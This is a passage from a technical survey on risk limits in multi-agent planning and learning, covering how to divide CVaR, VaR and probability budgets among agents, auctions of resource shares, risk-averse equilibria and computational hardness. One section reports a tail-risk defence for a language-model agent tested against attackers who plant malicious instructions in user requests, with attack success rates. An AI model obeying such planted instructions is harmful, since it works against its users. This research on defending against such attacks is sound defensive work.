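| Expected cost | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability of any loss | 8% | 7.84% | 4% | 8% |
| VaR | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| CVaR | 16 | 10.32 | 16 | 10 |
| Highest possible cost | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The team's expected cost equals the sum of the agents' expected costs, even when those costs depend on one another. A designer can therefore divide a limit on expected cost among the agents in any proportion, and the team will stay within the limit if every agent stays within its share. The team's highest possible cost is never more than the sum of the agents' highest possible costs. The two are equal when the agents are independent, because all the worst cases can then occur in the same run.

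For probabilities, the union bound from the section on chance constraints gives a safe division. If the probability that any of ten agents fails must be at most 1%, the designer can allow each agent a 0.1% probability of failure. If the agents fail independently, at least one fails in 0.996% of runs, so the individual limits are only slightly stricter than necessary. If they always fail together, the team fails in only 0.1% of runs, so the limits are ten times stricter than necessary.

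Value at risk (VaR) is the exception, because each agent can satisfy a VaR limit of 0 while the team violates it. Each agent's loss probability of 4% is below the tail fraction of 5%, so each has a VaR of 0. But at least one of two independent agents loses in 7.84% of runs, and both lose in 0.16%, so their total has a VaR of 10. With ten such agents, the team's VaR is 20, while the individual VaRs still add up to 0.

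The mistake is to divide the cost level while giving every agent the full tail fraction. Both have to be divided, because

$$P(C_1 + C_2 > x_1 + x_2) \le P(C_1 > x_1) + P(C_2 > x_2).$$

If the designer gives each agent half the tail fraction, 2.5%, each has a VaR of 10. The sum, 20, is then a safe but loose upper bound on the team's VaR at 5%.

### Why shares of CVaR are safe

Each agent in the example has a CVaR of 8, because four fifths of its worst 5% of runs cost 10. The team's CVaR is at most 16, however the agents' costs depend on each other. This is because CVaR is subadditive, meaning that the CVaR of a sum never exceeds the sum of the CVaRs.

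The proof uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Choose a threshold for each agent, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and use their sum as the team's threshold. The team's excess is never larger than the agents' excesses together:

$$(C_1 + C_2 - z_1 - z_2)_+ \le (C_1 - z_1)_+ + (C_2 - z_2)_+.$$

The right side can be larger because one agent's unused allowance does not reduce the other's excess there. Averaging both sides, dividing by $\alpha$ and adding the thresholds gives

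$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_1 + C_2) \le z_1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[(C_1 - z_1)_+]}{\alpha} + z_2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[(C_2 - z_2)_+]}{\alpha}.$$

This holds for every pair of thresholds. With the best threshold for each agent, the right side is the sum of their CVaRs. The argument doesn't depend on how the costs are related, and it extends to any number of agents.

Dividing a joint CVaR limit among agents is exact when their worst runs coincide and stricter than necessary otherwise. For the ten agents that each fail in 1% of runs, the separate CVaRs for the worst 1% of runs add up to 10. This sum equals the team's CVaR if the failures share a cause, but is seven times the team's CVaR if they are independent. Under a joint limit of 2, each agent's share is 0.2, so it may fail in only 0.2% of runs, although independent agents could each fail in 1% and still meet the joint limit. Dividing a probability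 limit, by contrast, wastes the most of it when the agents fail together.

Gautier, Rigter and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Constrained Planning for Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Resources*, avoid this waste by measuring how much each agent costs in the team's worst runs:

$$\mathrm{RC}_i = \mathbb{E}[\,C_i \mid C \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)\,].$$

For continuous costs, these risk contributions add up exactly to the team's CVaR. In the paper's example, two independent agents have normally distributed costs with means of 0 and 3. (The paper gives 2 as their variance, but its results fit a standard deviation of 2.) With a tail fraction of 0.05, the contributions are 2.9 and 5.9, and the team's CVaR is 8.8. The agents' own CVaRs are 4.1 and 7.1, which sum to 11.3 before rounding. An agent's contribution never exceeds its own CVaR, because its average cost over the team's worst runs can't exceed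 its average over the same fraction of its own worst runs. Adding these bounds across agents also shows that CVaR is subadditive.

A risk contribution depends on the other agents' policies, so the designer cannot fix it in advance. The algorithm of Gautier and colleagues adjusts it in rounds:

1. Every agent starts with the policy that earns it the most reward, ignoring cost.
2. The planner simulates the team and estimates its VaR, its CVaR and each agent's contribution.
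3. If the CVaR is too high, the planner picks the agent with the largest contribution relative to its expected reward and lowers that agent's target by a small step.
4. This agent plans again by itself, treating the others' contributions as constants, and the planner returns to step 2.

Suppose the team's VaR is 100 and the other agents contribute 85. The replanning agent then counts a run as bad if its own cost is at least 15. This is an approximation, because the others' costs vary, but the agent no longer has to plan over the states of the whole team. In a grid maze, planning for the whole team failed to finish within 5,000 seconds for anything larger than two agents on a five-by-five grid. The new algorithm handled larger problems, met the limit, and earned about as much reward as whole-team planning on the problems both could finish. It assumes that the agents' costs are independent.

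### Lowering an average limit

A designer can also keep the convenient average budget but set it low enough that the team rarely exceeds the real limit. Markov's inequality gives such a budget for any non-negative cost, but it is very conservative. *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs* (de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2017) obtains a much higher budget by assuming that the agents are independent.

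They study agents that share a resource such as electricity but cannot communicate while they act. Let agent $i$ use between 0 and $m_i$ units at a given moment, and let $U$ be the total use. Hoeffding's inequality states that, for independent agents,

$$P(U \ge \mathbb{E}[U] + t) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i m_i^2}\right).$$

Setting the right side equal to the permitted probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the safety margin. The average use must then stay below

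$$L^* = L - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)\,\sum_i m_i^2}{2}}.$$

Suppose 100 agents each use at most 1 unit, and their total use may exceed 50 units with probability at most 1%. Since $\ln 100 \approx 4.605$, the margin is $\sqrt{4.605 \times 100/2} \approx 15.2$, so the expected total use may be at most 34.8. The planner can enforce this cap with the usual linear program.

The formula printed in the paper adds the maxima $m_i$ instead of their squares. The two agree when every maximum is 1, but the printed one is unsafe for larger maxima. If each of 100 agents uses either 0 or 10 units and the limit is 500, the printed formula permits an average total of 452. Independent agents with that average would exceed the limit in about 14% of cases instead of the intended 1%.

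Even the correct cap is cautious, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution between 0 and each agent's maximum. If each of the 100 agents uses one unit with probability 0.348 and otherwise nothing, the total exceeds 50 about once in 1,500 times. The average total could rise from 34.8 to 39 and the chance of exceeding 50 would still be below 1%. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (Khonji, 2023) notes that policies from such bounds can be arbitrarily worse than the best permitted policy.

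The margin takes up a smaller share of the limit in larger teams, because the margin grows with the square root of the number of agents while the limit usually grows in proportion to that number. If the limit is half a unit per agent, the cap is 97% of the limit for 10,000 agents, 70% for 100 and only 4% for ten, and it falls below zero for nine.

To recover some of the lost reward, de Nijs and colleagues use simulation to relax Hoeffding's cap. They compute policies under the cap, simulate them many times, and raise the cap if overuse is rarer than permitted, repeating until overuse reaches the permitted rate. On problems with heating devices and Mars rovers, the relaxed method earned nearly as much as an ordinary average limit once there were enough agents. In the rover problem, it had about a hundredth as many violations as the average limit. In an advertising problem with 1,000 agents,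 the average limit led to overspending about half the time, as one would expect if the team plans to spend the whole budget on average.

The probability bound applies to each limit separately, so 24 hourly power limits with a tolerance of 1% each can allow an overload on 24% of days.

### What a cold evening does to the cap

Hoeffding's inequality requires independence because independent fluctuations mostly cancel out. If all 100 agents each use one unit in the same 34.8% of cases and nothing otherwise, their total use averages 34.8 units but exceeds the limit in 34.8% of cases.

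A much weaker connection between agents is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose the agents are 100 heaters. Each runs with probability 0.6 on the one evening in ten that is cold, and with probability 0.32 on other evenings. The average number running is still 34.8, and the correlation between any two heaters is only 0.03. But on cold evenings an average of 60 heaters run, so the total exceeds 50 on almost 10% of all evenings. Adding heaters doesn't help, because the effect of the cold grows in proportion to their number, while the safety margin grows only with the square root of that number.

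The simulation step can detect this problem only if the simulated heaters experience the same weather. If the simulation samples each heater's evening separately, overuse looks rare and the planner raises the cap. Without any assumption about dependence, the designer has to return to Markov's inequality, which allows an average use of only about 0.5.

Agents that can communicate occasionally need not fix their whole plan in advance. *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (de Nijs and Stuckey, 2020) lets them replan only when the risk of overuse becomes too high. This takes less computation and earns more reward than replanning all the time.

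### Auctioning shares

For small teams, an auction can work better than Hoeffding's cap. In Gautier, Lacerda and colleagues, in *Multi-Unit Auctions for Allocating Chance-Constrained Resources*, each agent submits bids with three numbers: an amount of the resource, the reward it expects to earn with that amount, and the probability $\varepsilon_i$ that it will need more. The auctioneer picks at most one bid per agent to maximise total reward. The amounts must fit within the limit, and the probabilities must satisfy

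$$\prod_i (1 - \varepsilon_i) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

If no agent exceeds its share of the joint risk limit, the team cannot exceed the limit. For example, three agents with violation probabilities of 1%, 1% and 3% meet a joint tolerance of 5%, since $0.99 \times 0.99 \times 0.97 \approx 0.951$.

The product formula also assumes independence, but here the assumption matters little. By the union bound, the probability that some agent exceeds its amount is at most the sum of the $\varepsilon_i$. For a tolerance of 5%, the product condition keeps that sum below 5.13%. Cold evenings can therefore push the probability only slightly above the tolerance, provided the agents include them when they estimate their own probabilities. The method leaves some of the resource unused, because it limits each agent's overuse even though that overuse often does no harm when another agent has units to spare.

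In a maze with two agents and a 5% tolerance for exceeding the resource limit, plans that limited only average use exceeded it in 25–50% of runs. The cap set with Hoeffding's inequality was between 0% and 10% of the real limit, so the agents could hardly use the resource. The auction kept more of the resource available and earned more reward. With 1,000 advertising agents, however, the cap relaxed by simulation earned more than the auction but took much longer to compute.

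The auction can also serve competing companies. An agent pays only if it exceeds its amount, and then pays the ordinary auction price divided by $\varepsilon_i$, its declared probability of exceeding it. An agent that accurately declares 1% pays 100 times the ordinary price in 1% of runs, which averages out to the ordinary price. If it exceeds its amount more often than declared, it pays more on average. Declaring too high a probability would reduce the payment, so the auctioneer has to compare declarations with actual overuse across many auctions.

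### Letting each agent minimise its own tail risk

Cooperative agents that learn by trial and error often receive only a common reward. Value factorisation gives each agent a score for its own actions, such that when each agent picks its highest-scoring action, the team takes its best joint action. After training, the agents can act without consulting one another. Most of these methods use expected return, the average of future reward.

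Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *RiskQ*, state the corresponding requirement for risk-averse teams, which they call the risk-sensitive individual-global-max condition, or RIGM. Let $Z(a)$ be the distribution of the team's return after joint action $a$, $Z_i(a_i)$ a distribution learned for agent $i$, and $\psi$ a risk measure such as the average of the worst returns. The condition is

$$\arg\max_a \psi[Z(a)] = \left(\arg\max_{a_1} \psi[Z_1(a_1)],\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} \psi[Z_n(a_n)]\right).$$

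It concerns how actions are chosen and sets no limit on harm. If returns are negative costs, the best joint action has the lowest tail cost.

An earlier method, *RMIX* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), gives every agent a return distribution and computes its CVaR. A neural network combines these CVaRs into one number for the team, which never falls when an agent's CVaR rises. Another network sets each agent's tail fraction at every step. Qiu and colleagues state that the combined number "is not the global CVaR value", and in general it cannot be, because a shared cause can change the team's CVaR without changing any agent's, as in the ten-agent example. RMIX won more simulated battles in the video game StarCraft II than methods based on expected return. But Shen and colleagues point out that its training searches for the joint action with the highest combined value, and satisfies RIGM only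 at a tail fraction of 1, where CVaR is the mean.

RiskQ combines whole distributions. A quantile $\theta(\omega)$ is the value that a share $\omega$ of outcomes do not exceed. RiskQ represents each quantile of the team's return as a weighted sum of the agents' quantiles at the same level:

$$\theta(\omega) = \sum_i k_i\, \theta_i(\omega), \qquad k_i \ge 0.$$

VaR is a single quantile and CVaR is an average of quantiles, so both split into the same weighted sum, $\psi[Z] = \sum_i k_i\, \psi[Z_i]$. Each term depends on one agent's action, so the agents maximise the sum when each maximises its own term. This proves RIGM for the distribution that RiskQ learns, though not necessarily for the true one.

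Adding quantiles with equal weights is exact if the agents' costs rise and fall together. Suppose a single number, such as wind speed, determines every agent's cost, and no cost falls when the wind rises. At the wind speed that only 5% of runs exceed, each agent's cost is at its 95% quantile, and the sum of these costs is the 95% quantile of the team's cost. For the two agents with a 4% loss probability, adding quantiles amounts to assuming that they always lose together. If their losses are independent, this gives a VaR of 0 when the true value is 10, and a CVaR of 16 when the true value is 10.32.

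RiskQ does not simply add up known costs. It fits the agents' distributions and the weights to the returns that the team actually receives, so it can correct such errors for one joint action. It cannot always correct them for all joint actions at once. Suppose two drones can each take the north or the south route, and each route independently becomes impassable in 1% of runs. A drone on an impassable route fails, at a cost of 1:

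| | Drone 2 north | Drone 2 south |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 north | CVaR 2 | CVaR 1.01 |
| Drone 1 south | CVaR 1.01 | CVaR 2 |

These are the average costs of the worst 1% of runs. The drones should take different routes, but no fixed weighted sum of one number per drone can produce this table, because in any such sum the two diagonal entries add up to the same total as the other two. If the drones try all four combinations equally often, the best fit gives each combination a value of about 1.5, so neither drone learns to avoid the other's route. The method therefore misses the benefit of spreading out, one of the main ways for a team to avoid failing together.

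Shen and colleagues tested whether this restriction matters in practice. More flexible versions of RiskQ did worse in two StarCraft II battles, so the restriction did not seem to hurt there. RiskQ also achieved the best possible return in a task where two agents must avoid a cliff, and learned fastest to avoid crashes in a car-following game. Results were poor when about half the agents used a different risk measure from the others. But these tests mostly measured wins and average returns, and none required the team to keep its tail cost below a limit. Liu and colleagues apply RIGM to costs in WCMASAC, which assumes that cases like the two routes do not occur.

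*Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) divides the reward among agents but applies a single safety penalty to the whole team. The penalty is based on the number of agents that have died and the number expected to die later, and it applies when this figure does not fall quickly enough from one step to the next. Hazra and colleagues reject separate penalties because an agent's death also depends on what the others did. When the updates for reward and safety conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of each. In StarCraft II it was safer and more successful than earlier methods. The agents learn whole distributions of return but still choose the actions with the highest average return, and the method sets no limit on the worst outcomes.

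### One tail budget for many steps

Designers can also divide a risk budget over time. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) divides one budget among the steps of a single language-model agent's work, such as looking up information, planning and using software tools. It does not divide risk among several agents.

Before each step, the method generates several possible outputs and uses fixed rules and a language model to score how harmful each would be. It then averages the worst scores, giving the highest ones the most weight, and compares the result with the remaining budget, which shrinks after every harmful step. If the risk is too high, the agent tries another action, and if several attempts fail, it stops with a safe standard answer.

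Pan and colleagues tested the method with four language models against attackers who put malicious instructions into the user's request. Attacks succeeded in 77% of cases without a defence and in 45% with the method. Replacing the tail measure with an average raised the attack success rate to 79%, and removing the shared budget raised it to 86%. Success on ordinary tasks stayed at a little over 60%. A smaller budget stopped more attacks but blocked more legitimate work.

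The steps share one budget, but each step's check uses the full tail fraction, so the checks do not guarantee the same limit for the whole workflow. Suppose the budget is 21, the tail fraction is 0.05, and every step costs 25 with probability 0.04 and otherwise nothing. Each step has an ordinary CVaR of 20 and passes its check until a loss occurs. Over ten steps, the total reaches 25 in 34% of runs, so the worst 5% of runs average 25, which exceeds the budget.

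If several agents drew on the shared budget at once, each could pass its own check even though together they exceeded the budget. This could happen, for example, if two drones both flew loudly.

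## Whether risk-averse agents have an equilibrium, and how hard it is to compute

A self-interested agent can be averse to risk without having to keep its risk below a limit. A delivery company, for example, might judge a policy by the average cost of its worst missions and try to minimize that average. When several such agents interact, they may have no equilibrium, and determining whether they have one can be intractable.

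### Why equilibrium proofs rely on averages

If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, its expected cost is the average of the two actions' expected costs. So if both actions are best replies to the other agents, every mixture of them is too, and the best replies form a convex set. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires this convexity, then guarantees an equilibrium in every game with finitely many agents and actions.

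CVaR does not average out in this way. For a fixed threshold, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is linear in the probabilities of the outcomes, and CVaR is the minimum over all thresholds. A minimum of linear functions is concave. If an agent takes action 1 with probability $q$ and action 2 otherwise, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}(\text{mixture}) \ge q\,\mathrm{CVaR}(\text{action 1}) + (1-q)\,\mathrm{CVaR}(\text{action 2}).$$

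Randomising therefore never beats the better of the two actions, and it can be worse than both. Subadditivity is a separate property, which concerns adding two agents' costs within one run. When the two actions tie, both may be best replies while no mixture of them is, and the fixed-point theorem then no longer applies.

### A pursuit without an equilibrium

Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, illustrate the problem with a small game by Crawford. Here it is with invented roles. A drone and a pursuer each choose the northern or the southern route without seeing the other's choice. If they meet, the drone pays and the pursuer gains the same amount:

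| | Drone north | Drone south |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuer north | drone pays 1 | 0 |
| Pursuer south | 0 | drone pays 2 |

If both care only about averages, there is an equilibrium in which each goes north with probability 2/3 and the drone's average cost is 2/3.

The drone now minimises its CVaR with a tail fraction of 0.5, while the pursuer still maximises its average gain. Suppose the pursuer goes north 75% of the time. If the drone always goes north, it incurs a cost of 1 in 75% of runs, so the worst half of its runs average 1. If it always goes south, it incurs a cost of 2 in 25% of runs, and the worst half also average 1. If it tosses a fair coin, it incurs a cost of 2 in 12.5% of runs and 1 in 37.5%, so the worst half average 1.25.

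The drone therefore never randomises. It goes north if the pursuer is there less than 75% of the time, and south if the pursuer is in the north more often than that. But the pursuer follows a drone whose route it can predict, and then the drone prefers the other route, so no pair of policies is an equilibrium. There isn't even a close approximation to one, because whatever the two do, at least one can improve its own measure by 0.1 or more.

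The same happens at every tail fraction below two thirds, but at two thirds or above, the old equilibrium remains an equilibrium. The drone then incurs a cost in at most two thirds of runs, so all its costs fall within the tail and its CVaR is proportional to its mean cost.

In Fiat and Papadimitriou's main example, a risk-averse agent maximises its average payoff minus the variance. They prove that in almost every game, such agents can only have an equilibrium in which none of them randomises. About 37% of large games with random payoffs have no equilibrium of that kind. The theorem assumes that a mixture is always strictly worse than the average of its parts. CVaR does not satisfy this assumption, as the pursuit with a large tail fraction shows.

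Some attitudes to risk do not prevent an equilibrium. An agent that minimises the probability of a cost above a fixed level is minimising the average of a quantity that is 0 or 1, so the usual existence results apply. Yekkehkhany, Murray and Nagi (2020), in *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Games*, prove that every finite game also has an equilibrium under another probability-based definition, in which agents compare how likely each strategy is to give a higher payoff. However, a game whose agents minimise value at risk may have no equilibrium, even though limiting value at risk to a given level is the same constraint as limiting the probability that the cost exceeds that level.

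Fiat and Papadimitriou also argue that it is NP-complete to decide whether two risk-averse players have an equilibrium. They turn a logic puzzle into a game in which any solution to the puzzle gives the players an equilibrium. If there is no solution, the players can always do better by moving to a pair of fallback actions, where they face Crawford's game. The printed proof has gaps, which Fiat and Papadimitriou acknowledged to Mavronicolas and Monien, who report this in *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations* (2015). That paper proves that the decision is NP-hard for two players who minimise mean cost plus a multiple of the variance or of the standard deviation. Neither paper states the result for CVaR.

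### Leaving out the agent's own coin toss

The drone has no equilibrium because it counts its own coin toss as a risk. In *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024), agents are averse only to the randomness of their opponents and the environment. In one version, an agent computes the risk of each action separately, then averages these risks using the probabilities with which it chooses the actions. Its loss is again linear in those probabilities, so the usual proof that an equilibrium exists applies.

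In the pursuit, each route has a CVaR of 1 when the pursuer goes north 75% of the time, so any mixture of routes also counts as 1. If the drone goes north with probability 2/3, the pursuer has no reason to change its policy either, so the two are in equilibrium.

Gangwani and Sinha (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Games via Coherent Risk Measures*, study games whose payoffs depend on outside events. The agents apply a risk measure, such as CVaR, only to the uncertainty from those events. These games have equilibria, but computing even an approximate one is PPAD-complete in general, as in ordinary games.

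### Risk aversion plus noise

Mazumdar and colleagues make the computation tractable by also letting the agents choose imperfectly. As in WCMASAC, an agent plays better actions more often but does not always play the best one. The resulting joint policy is called a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium.

They describe risk through an imagined adversary. For each agent $i$, the adversary replaces the opponents' true policies $\pi_{-i}$ with some other behaviour $p$ that raises the agent's cost, and pays a penalty $D$ for the difference:

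$$f_i = \max_p \left\{ \mathbb{E}_p[\text{cost}] - D(p, \pi_{-i}) \right\}.$$

If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence divided by a number $\tau$, the result is the entropic risk, $\tfrac{1}{\tau} \log \mathbb{E}[e^{\tau C}]$. A larger $\tau$ means more risk aversion. For example, a cost that is 2 with probability 25% and 0 otherwise has a mean of 0.5. Its entropic risk is 0.95 at $\tau = 1$ and 1.72 at $\tau = 5$, and it approaches 2 as $\tau$ grows.

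Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the strength of the noise in agent $i$'s choices. For two agents, the condition is

$$\varepsilon_1 \varepsilon_2 \ge \kappa_1 \kappa_2,$$

where $\kappa_i$ measures how sharply agent $i$'s penalty curves as the opponent's policy changes. It depends on the risk measure and the type of noise, but not on the rewards. In the two cases that Mazumdar and colleagues work out, $\kappa_i = 1/\tau_i$, and the condition becomes

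$$\varepsilon_1 \tau_1 \cdot \varepsilon_2 \tau_2 \ge 1.$$

Agents that are more risk-averse therefore need less noise. If both agents have $\tau = 10$, a noise level of 0.1 is enough. At that level, with the common logit form of noise, an agent whose two options differ in loss by 1 picks the better one 99.995% of the time.

To compute the equilibrium, the algorithm treats the imagined adversaries as extra players and trains all players with a no-regret method, which does about as well on average as the best fixed policy in hindsight. In most games, such learning leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which needs a mediator. Under the condition above, each agent can average its own policies over the course of learning, and these separate averages form an equilibrium. In a Markov game with a fixed number of steps, the algorithm works backwards from the last step and solves one such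 game in every state.

With more than two agents, each agent's noise must be at least the sum of the $\kappa$ values that the others have towards it. For ten agents with $\tau = 10$, the minimum noise is 0.9, compared with 0.1 for two agents. At 0.9, a logit agent choosing between two options picks the one that is better by 1 only 75% of the time.

The theorem requires $D$ to be jointly convex, meaning that the penalty halfway between two situations is at most the average of the penalties in them. With three or more agents, this rules out a $D$ that penalises the adversary for any departure from independent play. Suppose two opponents always go north in one situation and always south in another, and the adversary imagines exactly that, so the penalty is zero in both. Halfway between, the real opponents each toss their own coin, while the imagined ones still go north together or south together,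 so the penalty is positive. The requirement can hold if $D$ compares each opponent's imagined behaviour with that opponent's actual policy separately. The adversary can then correlate the opponents without penalty, so the agent prepares for them to act together.

The theorem does not cover CVaR, even for two agents. CVaR's adversary can multiply any probability by up to $1/\alpha$ without penalty, but the penalty for going beyond that is infinite. No finite amount of noise compensates for this jump in the penalty.

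Mazumdar and colleagues compared their equilibria with human play in 13 laboratory games, all two-player variants of matching pennies, much like the pursuit. For every game, they found parameters in the computable range that reproduced people's average behaviour to within 1%. But they chose the parameters separately for each game, fitting up to four parameters to two observed frequencies. The computable range therefore includes humanlike play, but the comparison does not test whether the theory predicts it.

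### Large state spaces

The backward algorithm needs a value for every joint action in every state. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, avoid this by describing each state and joint action with $d$ numerical features. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the agents' total incentive to deviate then grows roughly as

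$$\sqrt{K d^3 H^3},$$

times factors for the range of values and the risk measure, plus the accumulated errors of the approximations. The number of states does not appear. Apart from those errors, halving the average incentive to deviate takes four times as many episodes.

One test was a stag hunt on a 9-by-9 grid. Two agents earn 4 each if they hunt the stag together and 2 each if both hunt hares, but an agent that hunts the stag alone earns nothing. The most risk-averse teams hunted hares and earned about 20 per episode, compared with about 60 for the least risk-averse. When one partner malfunctioned at random, the hare hunters kept most of their return, while the stag hunters' returns dropped sharply. In the cooking game Overcooked, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return when the partner malfunctioned 30% of the time. Agents trained towards a Nash equilibrium kept less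 than 40%.

Gonzales and colleagues also state that the equilibrium is unique and changes smoothly with the estimated rewards, but this is true only with enough noise. Suppose two nearly risk-neutral agents with logit noise of 0.1 choose between two actions, and each earns 1 if their choices match. They have at least three equilibria: both nearly always choose the first action, both nearly always choose the second, or each chooses either action with equal probability.

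### From risk-averse objectives to limits

All these results concern agents' preferences, not constraints on their actions. Without a budget on tail risk, a risk-averse agent accepts more of it if the reward is high enough. A variant of the pursuit shows that the existence results do not carry over directly to a CVaR limit.

The drone may have no equilibrium strategy if its routes have the same costs as the two policies in the earlier coin-toss example. The northern route always costs 10, and the southern route costs 100 in 1% of runs and nothing otherwise. The average cost of the worst tenth of runs may be at most 11. The drone earns 1 if it avoids the pursuer, and the pursuer earns 1 if it finds the drone. Either route alone has a CVaR of 10 whatever the pursuer does, so the drone always has a policy strictly below the limit. But a fair coin toss between the routes has a CVaR of 14.5, and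 the limit only permits policies that go north at least 89% of the time or at most about 1% of the time. There is no equilibrium because the pursuer can always guess the drone's usual route, and the drone then wants to switch. The Slater condition would guarantee an equilibrium under an expected-cost limit, but it does not under a CVaR limit.

If the CVaR calculation ignores the drone's own coin toss, every mixture has a CVaR of 10, and an equilibrium exists in which both players toss fair coins. But the worst tenth of the drone's runs then cost 14.5 on average, which is above the limit. If costs are never negative and every action the agent uses meets the limit $d$ on its own, the true CVaR is at most $2d$. This is because, with the threshold at $d$, each action has an expected excess of at most $\alpha d$, so the mixture does too, and the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives a bound of $d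 + \alpha d/\alpha = 2d$. Limiting each action's CVaR to $d/2$ therefore keeps the true CVaR within $d$. If the limit applies only to the average over the agent's actions, the true CVaR can be as high as $d/\alpha$.

Extending this to Markov games would require further changes. The backward algorithm applies the risk measure separately at each step, so, as in the storm example, it does not measure the average cost of the worst missions. To measure that average, the state would have to include the running total of costs. With almost-sure limits, the designer would have to remove the forbidden actions first, because a noisy agent takes every available action with positive probability.

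Noise might help with limits on average cost. The tractability conditions do not depend on the rewards, so they still hold after cost, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, is subtracted from reward. If there is also enough noise to make the equilibrium unique, the average cost changes smoothly with the multiplier instead of jumping past the budget as it does in the slow-fast game.

### How hard each limit is for one controller

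With a single controller there is no equilibrium to find, so any extra difficulty comes from the constraint. An expected-cost constraint adds little difficulty if the controller may randomise, because a linear program then finds the best policy in polynomial time. If the controller must be deterministic, the problem is NP-hard, because it includes the knapsack problem as a special case.

Under the other constraints, the controller has to track the cost so far. If costs are small whole numbers, a linear program over pairs of state and cost so far still solves the problem exactly. For CVaR, the controller solves one program per threshold and keeps the best result.

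When costs have many digits, all these problems are NP-hard. For the almost-sure constraint, this again follows from the knapsack problem. A chance constraint is at least as hard, because adding a first step that breaks the limit with probability $\delta$, whatever the controller does, forces every other run to stay within it. For CVaR, the reduction sets each knapsack item's value equal to its weight, so that reward equals cost. A CVaR limit of $d$ then allows an average reward of $d$ only if every run costs exactly $d$. Finding the best policy therefore requires determining whether some set of items weighs exactly $d$, which is also NP-hard.

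McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives one approximation algorithm for expected-cost, chance, almost-sure and anytime constraints. In polynomial time, it finds a policy that earns at least as much as the best permitted policy but may exceed a limit by a chosen amount $\varepsilon$. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can have a better kind of guarantee. This was the first such result for chance constraints and for combinations of constraint types. For example, a drone operator might need to limit average noise, the probability of a near-collision and the battery used in any run.

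Rounding costs down, as for anytime constraints, also works for CVaR, which is not on that list. Rounding each step's cost down to a multiple of $\varepsilon/H$ lowers the total cost of a run, and therefore CVaR, by at most $\varepsilon$. Every policy permitted under the true costs is still permitted under the rounded ones, so the best policy for the rounded costs earns at least as much as the true optimum, and its true CVaR is at most $d + \varepsilon$. For a mission of 360 steps that cost at most 1 each, with $\varepsilon = 1$, the controller has to distinguish about 130,000 totals.

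Polynomial time here means polynomial in the size of a table that lists every joint action. A problem with ten drones, three speed commands per drone, 1,000 joint states, 360 steps and 101 possible totals has about two trillion variables. Even 1,000 joint states is very few, since ten drones that can each be in 100 positions have $10^{20}$ joint states.

### Correlated play under limits

A mediator who recommends actions usually makes equilibria easy to compute, because the correlated equilibria of an ordinary game form a convex set that a linear program can search. *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) examines how far this holds when players have expected-cost limits. Phi is the set of deviations the definition considers, such as all rules of the form "when told to go north, go south instead". A joint distribution over actions is a constrained Phi-equilibrium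 if it meets the limits and no player can gain by a deviation in Phi that meets that player's own limits.

These equilibria need not form a convex set. Suppose a player has a budget of 1. Under one equilibrium, a deviation would gain 3 but cost 1.5, which exceeds the budget. Under another, the same deviation would lose 1 and cost 0.5. If the mediator tosses a fair coin to choose between the two equilibria, the deviation gains 1 and costs 1 on average. It is then permitted and profitable, so the mixture is not an equilibrium.

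Bernasconi and colleagues show that computing constrained Phi-equilibria is intractable in general, so the polynomial-time result of Chen, Ma and Zhou does not extend to every such problem. An approximate equilibrium that maximises a given goal, such as total reward, can be computed in polynomial time if either the number of constraints or the number of actions per player is fixed. If no player's constraints depend on what the others do, an exact equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time, and the players can also learn an approximate one without central control. Limits on motor wear meet this condition, but limits on collisions do not. McMahan's anytime-constrained equilibria avoid the convexity problem differently, because the permitted joint actions in each state are fixed in advance.

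| Constraint | Exact solution, one controller | Approximation, one controller | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Polynomial time; NP-hard for deterministic policies | Needed only for deterministic policies; may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$ | Equilibrium exists under a Slater condition; PPAD-complete to compute; correlated play intractable in general |
| Chance | NP-hard; easy if costs take few values | Full reward, limit exceeded by up to $\varepsilon$ | Like expected cost, if all agents observe the cost so far |
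| CVaR | NP-hard; easy if costs take few values | The same, by rounding costs | Equilibrium may not exist, even under a Slater condition |
| Almost-sure and anytime | NP-hard; easy if costs take few values | Full reward, limit exceeded by up to $\varepsilon$ | Correlated equilibrium exists if any joint policy is feasible; with two budgets, finding a feasible one is NP-hard |
| Several types at once | At least as hard as each part | Full reward, limits exceeded by up to $\varepsilon$ | At least as hard as each part |

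## What tail limits cost in reward and data

Complexity results describe the worst case, so they do not show how much reward a trained agent gives up to avoid very costly runs, or how many runs it takes to check that it avoids them. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) has the fullest measurements of both reward and tail cost, but all of them are for single agents.

### Five standard algorithms among hazards

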